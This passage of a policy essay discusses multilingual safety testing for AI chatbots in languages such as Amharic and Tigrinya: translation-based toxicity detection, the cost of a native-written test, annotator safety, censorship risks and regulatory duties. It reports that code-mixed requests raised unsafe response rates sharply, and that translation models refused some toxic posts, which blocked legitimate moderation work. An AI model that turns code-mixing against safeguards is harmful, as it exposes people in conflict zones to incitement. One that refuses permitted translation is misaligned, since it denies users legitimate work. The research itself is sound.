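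The cheaper option is to translate messages into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this with classifying the original text in 17 languages, including Amharic. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages for which the researchers had only off-the-shelf classifiers, and in three of the seven with a classifier trained on similar posts. The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because the researchers took the best result for each language and translation gave them more combinations to choose from. With one classifier fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16.

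Translating posts before classifying them helped less in languages with less text and poorer translation, which are the languages where people most need the help. Translation models also refused to translate some toxic posts, so the classifier never received a usable version of them. Retraining a model specifically for translation reduced these refusals in every language, but it could make detection worse in low-resource ones.

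*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation is most likely to change the meaning of messages in dialect, in mixed languages and in languages with complex word forms. Mixed language also causes problems when nothing is translated. Banerjee and colleagues report that blending two languages in a request, as many bilingual people do every day, raised the unsafe rate from about 9% to 69%.

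Translation is a reasonable stopgap for Somali or Pashto. A small classifier is probably better for languages such as Amharic, Tigrinya and Hausa, where native speakers have labelled a few thousand posts that can be used to train it.

### The price of a native-written test

The automatic checks failed in the Hausa study, in MULBERE and in HaloGuard's Amharic trial. Native speakers can avoid those failures by writing the requests and judging the answers. Developers need a test to tell whether any of these remedies worked, although testing does not itself make a model safer.

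The estimate below is for a test that sends 500 requests in one language, half harmful and half harmless, once to each of three models. The times are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requests | 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Review by another native speaker | 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Labelling 1,500 answers | Two people, 3 minutes each | 150 |
| Settling disagreements | A third person, 5 minutes on a quarter of the answers | 31 |
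| Training | Four people, 10 hours each | 40 |
| Total | | 388 |

This work costs about $7,800 at $20 an hour for people in the region, or about $15,500 at $40 an hour for speakers in Europe or North America. A coordinator (120 hours at $50 an hour), counselling, secure equipment and the use of the models might add $8,100, bringing the total to between $16,000 and $24,000.

These rates are far above what the industry has sometimes paid. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home $2 an hour or less.

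Collecting ten answers to each request instead of one would give a steadier result, but labelling them all by hand would add $33,000 to $65,000. A developer could instead label a sample by hand and use it to correct a judge model's rates.

The commercial market for Tigrinya or Somali is small, but 70 to 100 subscribers paying $20 a month would cover the cost of a test in a year. Fixing the problems the test finds costs more, because it takes new training data, a better guard and reviewers who stay available. The test also needs new requests as the fighting changes what people say. Few customers choose a chatbot because it refuses harmful requests in Masalit, so public or charitable funders will probably have to pay for the smallest languages, as the Lacuna Fund did for AfriHate.

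Protecting the people who write test requests is harder than paying for the work. They could face threats like those against the moderators in Nairobi. A soldier at a checkpoint who finds a file of invented calls to violence on a laptop may not believe that it is research. Payment records and author lists can also identify the people involved.

Hiring annotators abroad lowers the risk to them but not to their relatives at home, and emigrants may not know the newest slurs. In a civil war, two annotators from the same side who label the same answer may agree that an insult to the other side is harmless. Each pair should come from different communities, even though this will create more disagreements for the third person to settle.

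### Better detection also helps censors

A filter that can detect threats in Tigrinya can also detect criticism of the government if someone changes its instructions, which is especially easy with a dynamic guard. Lucas and colleagues report that at least 22 countries mandate automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. They cite a 2023 count by Freedom House, a group that monitors political rights, but that count also included countries whose laws only encourage such moderation.

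In Myanmar, for example, the military added an offence to the penal code within weeks of the 2021 coup that covers spreading "false news" and carries up to three years in prison. It has since jailed people for Facebook posts. Documents leaked in 2025 showed that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had supplied Myanmar with equipment that inspects internet traffic and blocks tools for evading censorship. The documents also listed Ethiopia as a customer.

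None of this required software that could interpret Burmese well. Officers and informers could read the posts, and the equipment could block connections without analysing what messages meant. A good Burmese classifier would let the authorities search millions of messages by meaning, which no number of informers can do, and this is a serious reason for caution.

One reply is that poor detection hinders foreign companies more than government censors, because governments already have fluent readers and the companies mostly do not. This is true of public posts from well-known critics, but the worry about scale remains.

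A better reply is that withholding a safety filter would often do little to hinder a government, because a ministry could already take the open model that did best in the AFRIGUARD test and give it its own list of forbidden subjects. This reply fails for languages that no model handles well. Speakers of Masalit might reasonably prefer that their language stay hard for machines to read, and Lucas and colleagues argue that communities have a right to refuse. They suggest communities could permit research on their language data but forbid commercial use, and cite Māori communities in New Zealand that kept control of theirs.

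The remedies also differ in how useful they would be to a censor. Training a chatbot to refuse incitement produces no list of suspects, but anyone can use a published guard or a set of labelled posts, and account monitoring creates records that a government can demand. The objection is therefore much stronger against monitoring than against safety training. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping logs only briefly, controlling access to datasets (as the Hausa team plans to do), and testing whether their filters block ordinary political speech. Lucas and colleagues want false refusals published alongside unsafe response rates for every language, which would reveal some of the wrongful blocking of political speech.

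### Who has a duty to act

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for ways its products harm people, and prevent or repair that harm. In conflict zones, UN experts call for heightened due diligence, which means the company also studies the conflict itself, including who is fighting, what sets off violence and how its product might affect either. For a chatbot developer, that would reasonably include testing the product in the main local languages before promoting it there.

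BSR relied on these principles when it said that Facebook was linked to the harm in Myanmar but had not contributed to it. A developer whose model writes the incitement would find it harder to claim that it had not contributed. But the principles are not law, so no court can enforce them directly.

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. However, the Act focuses on risks to the EU, so harm confined to Ethiopia or Myanmar largely falls outside these duties.

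A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Neither the Act nor the code lists languages for testing. Evaluators under the code should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and such an attacker can use a translation program. This is a good argument for testing weapons requests in Amharic, but not for testing incitement, which is not one of the four risks.

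The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider linguistic factors when they assess risks, and to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Facebook must therefore publish a figure for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Amharic.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several leading companies promised to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, but they face no penalty if they fail to do so. Lucas and colleagues note that developers do not even routinely list the languages their models support, and want regulators to require safety results for each language. The Kenyan case against Meta may show whether a court will hold a technology company liable for harm in a language it moderated badly.
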